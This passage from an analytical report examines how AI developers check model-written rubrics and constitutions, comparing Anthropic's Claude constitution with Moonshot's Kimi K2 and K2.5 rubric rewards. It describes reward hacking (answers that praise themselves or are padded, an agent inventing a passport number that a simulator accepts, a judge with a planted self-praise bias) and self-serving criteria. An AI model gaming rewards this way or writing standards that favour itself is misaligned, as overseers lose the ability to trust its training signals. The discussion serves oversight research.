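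### What each way of reviewing can catch

Developers can ask people to approve drafts, write some rubrics independently, grade answers without the rubric, or score a hidden set of answers. The table lists what one would expect each method to catch, based on how it works. It does not report measured detection rates.

| Method | Wrong criterion | Omission | Self-serving criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
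| Approving drafts | Likely, if the error is visible in the text | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Writing rubrics independently and comparing | Likely, if the two rubrics conflict | Likely, if the expert thinks of the missing point | Possible, as an item the expert didn't write |
| Grading answers without the rubric | Possible, if the criterion changes the score of a sampled answer | Possible, if a sampled answer has the fault | Possible, if the sample includes other models' answers |
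| Scoring a hidden set | Shows up as lower agreement, without the cause | The same | The same, if the set includes other models' answers |

Having people approve a model's drafts is the cheapest method per rubric, and it can correct plain errors such as the wrong diagnoses in Shi and colleagues' drafts. It works best when the reviewer can also see a few answers and the scores the rubric gives them. The simulated files served this purpose for the experts in *PPT-Eval*.

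A reviewer can spot omissions in a model's draft more easily by comparing it with a rubric written independently. For example, a doctor's rubric for a question about a child's fever might penalise invented evidence when the model's doesn't. But two experts' rubrics will also differ, as the low agreement among Google's developers suggests, so a developer should have two experts write rubrics for some of the same prompts. If the model's rubrics differ from each expert's about as much as the experts' differ from each other, the differences alone are no reason to distrust the model's.

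Grading answers without the rubric can catch faults that neither the model nor the expert anticipated. An omission from the rubric typically shows up as a bad answer with a high score, so graders should read many answers that scored highly under the rubric, including recent ones from the policy in training. They also need enough time to check facts, because an invented clinical trial can look convincing to a doctor who reads the answer once.

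A hidden set measures how far the rubric's scores are from people's, as long as nobody adjusts the rubric to fit it, but it doesn't identify the cause of any gap. It is also vulnerable to criteria drift, because if graders' standards change over the first 50 answers, their early and late scores measure different things. The developer could measure this change by having the graders rescore some of the early answers at the end, without seeing their first scores.

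The order of the methods also matters, because an expert who has read the model's draft can no longer write an independent rubric. The expert should first write criteria from the prompt, then grade answers, and then read the draft and compare it with both. People who have seen neither rubric should score the hidden set. For a sample of prompts, this takes little more work than doing the same steps in another order, and it keeps the draft from influencing the evidence used to check it.

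## What AI developers say they do

To judge how well a company reviews model-written criteria, an outsider needs to know who wrote them, which model applies them and what people checked. Usually only the developer can supply this. Its reports are good evidence of what it intended and how it set up its training, but weaker evidence that the method worked, because the developer chooses what to publish and usually runs the tests itself. A developer's admission of a fault deserves more trust than a claim of success, since companies have little reason to invent faults.

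### Claude models as co-authors

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" as authors, after five named people. According to the acknowledgements, these models commented on drafts and often wrote first-draft text for the human authors. Amanda Askell wrote most of the document. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections and led the revision of the autumn 2025 draft, and Chris Olah drafted much of the material on Claude's nature and psychology.

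The models therefore did more than proofread, but people wrote most of the text. The acknowledgements don't specify which models were used, which passages began as their drafts, or how much of their wording remains. Anchoring may affect people who review rubrics. If it also affects people who write constitutions, a model's first draft can influence a passage even after a person has rewritten every sentence.

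The description of Claude's character shows why it matters whether a person or a model wrote a passage. Askell and colleagues hope that Claude will have intellectual curiosity, warmth and a playful wit. If a Claude model had drafted that list by describing how it already talked, the list would be a self-serving criterion, though a very general one. There is no evidence that this happened, but the acknowledgements don't rule it out. A version history that marked the model-written passages and the changes people made to them would help settle the question.

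### Who has the final say

People led the revisions and treat the models' views as advice. Anthropic wants to know when a Claude model disagrees with the constitution. It currently asks its models for feedback and hopes to develop more formal mechanisms. Askell and colleagues write that a model's objections to its work could change Anthropic's approach, but that the company would have to balance any changes against its commercial strategy and other considerations. Their conclusion includes no example of an objection or of a passage changed because of one.

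Anthropic's general reason for keeping people in charge of Claude is that training is imperfect. A particular Claude model could have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to find and correct them. The same reasoning applies to letting a model draft the next model's constitution. A model with a mistaken view could write it into that constitution, and the mistake would then be harder to find because the next model would be doing what its constitution recommends.

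Askell and colleagues also hope that Claude will come to endorse the document's core values after careful reflection. Such agreement is weak evidence that the values are right. If a company trained one model on a constitution that favours blunt criticism and another on one that favours gentle criticism, each model would probably endorse its own constitution. Disagreement is more informative, because it has persisted despite training towards agreement.

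Earlier Claude models may be slightly better reviewers because they were trained on an older constitution, but they come from the same company and share much of their training with the new model. Askell and colleagues suggest that the model in training might eventually contribute to the constitution, which would make its agreement with it even harder to interpret.

The constitution's acknowledgements also name 16 outside commenters, including two clergymen, but don't describe their criticisms. Comments from people with such different backgrounds are a better check for omissions than more feedback from Claude, although readers can't tell what the comments changed.

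### From the constitution to training data

In its announcement of Claude's constitution, Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to make several kinds of training data. These include material that helps a model learn the constitution, conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can use all of these to train later versions of Claude.

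To produce the rankings, Claude has to decide what the constitution means in a particular case. Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of separate principles. The new one mostly gives reasons and leaves Claude to use its judgement, with firm rules only for a few high-stakes behaviours. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate.

Claude's constitution gives the example of a user who asks for "a word that means happy". The user may want several options, so giving a single word might take the request too literally. Suppose a Claude model has to rank answers that offer one word, five words and fifty words. The example suggests that five may be better than one, but it gives no upper limit, so the model has to set one. Its choice then enters the training data for the next model. Even if people had written every sentence of the constitution,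 Claude would still be writing part of the standard that training applies.

A model can also fail to apply a clear passage. In the experiment by Gaebler and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B still favoured sycophantic answers when it ranked them with this constitution in its prompt. Claude may do better, but only comparing its rankings with people's could show this. The announcement doesn't state how many of Claude's rankings people check, or how often those people agree with Claude.

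Anthropic promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution, for example in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. Such reports can reveal faults in how a Claude model ranked training answers, provided the model judging the test doesn't make the same mistake. If one Claude model misreads a passage of the constitution when it ranks the answers, and another misreads it the same way when it judges a test in a tool such as Petri, the trained model will pass.

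### Kimi K2's self-critique rubric reward

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has published more detail about its rubrics. In the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), it describes how it trained a model with about a trillion parameters. Programs checked the answers where they could, for example in mathematics and coding. For creative writing and open-ended questions, Moonshot used a "self-critique rubric reward", in which Kimi K2 judges its own answers. It works as follows:

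1. Before reinforcement learning, K2 learns to judge answers from a mixture of public and in-house preference data.
2. In the role of "actor", K2 writes several responses to a prompt.
3. In the role of "critic", K2 compares the responses in pairs, using a set of rubrics, and ranks them.
4. These preferences supply the reward for training the actor.
5. Results from tasks with checkable answers keep updating the critic during training.

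The critic uses three groups of rubrics:

| Group | What it covers | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Clarity and relevance; conversational fluency and engagement; an objective tone without flattery | Not stated |
| Prescriptive | No opening compliments; no explanation of why the response is good | Not stated |
| Context-specific | Particular kinds of instruction | Moonshot's data team |

"Self-critique" therefore means that the model applies the rubrics to its own answers. Moonshot doesn't claim that K2 wrote any of them.

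The prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking. For example, an answer that ends with an explanation of how fully it meets the user's request might get a higher score from a critic without being any better. The self-praise bias that Wang and colleagues planted in a judge shows how harmful this can be.

Moonshot can make some of the printed rubrics mandatory, but K2 may weigh the rest against its "internal priors", the preferences it already has. For example, the critic might rank a long, warm reply above a short one even though the core rubric rewards brevity. A person who approved every rubric would not have approved these preferences, which aren't written down anywhere.

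### What checkable tasks can correct

Step 5 is meant to keep the critic accurate while the policy changes. Suppose K2 writes two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the critic prefers a polished one with the wrong answer. The answer key shows that the critic chose wrongly, and the update trains it to give less credit for polish. Moonshot expects the improvement to carry over to tasks that have no answer key.

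This transfer is plausible for skills that both kinds of task require, such as noticing a gap in an argument, but Moonshot's description of the method includes no measurement of it. One way to measure it would be to compare the critic's rankings of essays or stories with people's rankings, before and after the updates.

Some preferences, such as whether a eulogy should contain jokes, have no counterpart among checkable tasks, so the critic cannot learn them from mathematics problems. Training on those problems also does little to make the critic favor caution, because a correct answer is rewarded whether or not the model expresses doubt.

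In an appendix to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, Moonshot warns that its rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. It attributes this to rules that penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and to a core rubric that rewards a single, clear answer when a user asks for a choice. For example, if someone asks which of two job offers to accept without mentioning the pay or the location, an answer that picks one fits the core rubric better than an answer that asks for the missing facts.

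Moonshot writes in the appendix that its prescriptive rules prohibit hedging, but neither of the two rules it prints does so. They forbid compliments and explanations of why a response is good, so as written they allow a hedge such as "I might be wrong". Moonshot may have left a rule out of the list, or the critic may read the ban on self-justification as a ban on any comment about the answer's quality. Either way, a reviewer who read only the two printed rules would have missed a problem Moonshot already knew about.

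Other parts of the training may limit the damage. Moonshot trained a separate judge to flag factual claims that the material given to the model doesn't support. For instruction-following tasks, another check looks for answers that falsely claim to have done what the user asked. Neither helps much with the job offers, because an answer can be too confident without making a false claim.

The best outside evidence in the report comes from users. On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, a public site where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. The ranking, based on more than 3,000 votes, shows that people liked K2's answers, but not how much the rubrics contributed. It is also a poor test for overconfidence, because voters who don't know the answer may prefer the response that sounds more certain.

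### Rubrics for simulated tasks

Moonshot also used rubrics to choose examples for the supervised training that came before reinforcement learning. To teach K2 to use software tools, it collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones. It then created thousands of agents with different tools and instructions and gave them tasks, each with a rubric that set out what counted as success, how the agent should use its tools, and which points to check along the way.

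A language model plays the user, a simulator returns the tools' results, and a judge model compares the agent's work with the rubric. K2 trains only on attempts that meet the success criteria. Moonshot doesn't say who wrote these rubrics or whether people reviewed them. The process produced tens of thousands of examples, so people probably didn't write each rubric by hand.

With so many simulated parts, the rubric and the simulator can both miss the same error. For example, a rubric for booking a flight might require the agent to search, choose and confirm. If the simulator accepts any passport number, an agent that invents one will complete all three steps, and its run will become a training example. A rubric that prescribes how to use the tools could also reject a good solution that uses them differently, much as Gemini's draft rubrics rejected some valid fixes in the study by Shi and colleagues.

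Moonshot acknowledges that simulation has limits. For coding and software engineering, it adds real environments that run the agent's code and check it with tests. These tests provide outside evidence, which simulated tasks such as booking a flight lack.

Kimi K2's safety training similarly combines human and automated work. People wrote the first prompts, covering risks such as violence and fraud. An attacking model then developed harder versions, and a judge used a rubric for each task to decide whether an attack had succeeded. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* doesn't identify who wrote these rubrics.

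### Later Kimi models

According to its next report, the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot has extended this approach and now uses generative reward models to evaluate coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished artifacts, as well as chat. Where programs can verify a result, these evaluations supplement the verified reward. They cover qualities that a program can't easily check, such as helpfulness, the right level of detail and an artifact's appearance.

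To reduce reward hacking, Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics suited to different kinds of task. This should help if the rubrics have different weaknesses. If one gives too much credit for length and another doesn't, padding an answer raises the reward less. But if they all favour confident wording, alternating between them won't correct the overconfidence that Moonshot described in K2. In its account of these reward models, Moonshot doesn't say who wrote the rubrics or measure how much hacking they prevented.

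K2 also acted as a judge during K2.5's training, checking answers to synthetic visual puzzles. K2.5 started from K2 and learned partly from K2's answers, so the two may make the same mistakes.

Published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, give outsiders another way to check. Moonshot released the full weights of its latest model with the report *Kimi K3* (2026). Researchers could give the model questions that lack essential information and count how often it asks for more or expresses doubt. This would show whether the model is overconfident, whatever rubrics Moonshot used, but not which criterion caused the overconfidence.

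### Models that rate work on their own development

Developers also use models to measure how far AI has taken over the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that public benchmarks can't show this and that measuring it requires evidence from inside AI companies. Some outside tests have also become too easy. On CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. METR, which measures how long a task models can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

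This is a good argument for collecting internal evidence, but outsiders have less control over the measurement. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of automated research, using its own models to make the ratings. Such a measure depends on the definition of automated work and the model that applies it, and both need checking.

To check how the model applies the definition, researchers could rate a random sample of projects themselves, without seeing the model's ratings. They could then use their ratings to correct the index, as the doctors' verdicts corrected the judge's score in the earlier example.

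A rising index needs a further check, because a newer model may rate the same work differently. Suppose one model rates 5% of February's projects as mostly automated, and its successor rates 20% of August's that way. If the successor also rates February's projects and gets 12%, 7 of the 15 percentage points of increase come from switching models. People would still have to decide what "mostly automated" should mean. For example, they might disagree about a project in which a person had the idea and a model did everything else.

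### What the developers have disclosed

The table compares these accounts with the DeepSeek and Google papers described earlier. The papers show what their researchers tried, which may differ from how either company trains its products. An outside check means evidence from programs, reference answers or people outside the company. "Not stated" means that the developer's account doesn't answer the question, though the company may still carry out checks it hasn't published.

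| Developer | Criteria written by | Applied by | Human review disclosed | Outside check disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude's constitution | People, with some first drafts by Claude models | Claude, when it ranks responses for training | Yes for the text; not stated for the rankings | 16 named commenters on the text; not stated for the rankings |
| Moonshot, K2 core and prescriptive rubrics | Not stated | Kimi K2 | Not stated | Checkable tasks update the critic; no check of the rubrics stated |
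| Moonshot, K2 context-specific rubrics | Its data team | Kimi K2 | People wrote them; further review not stated | The same |
| Moonshot, K2 tool-use rubrics | Not stated | A judge model | Not stated | Tests that run the code, for coding tasks |
| Moonshot, K2.5 rubrics | Not stated | Generative reward models | Not stated | Verified rewards where available; no check of the rubrics stated |
| DeepSeek, research by Liu and colleagues | The reward model | The reward model | Some human preference labels; review of the principles not stated | Mathematics answers checked by rule |
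| Google, research by Shi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with edits by developers | A judge model and people | One developer edited each rubric and another confirmed the edits | A correct fix for each bug |
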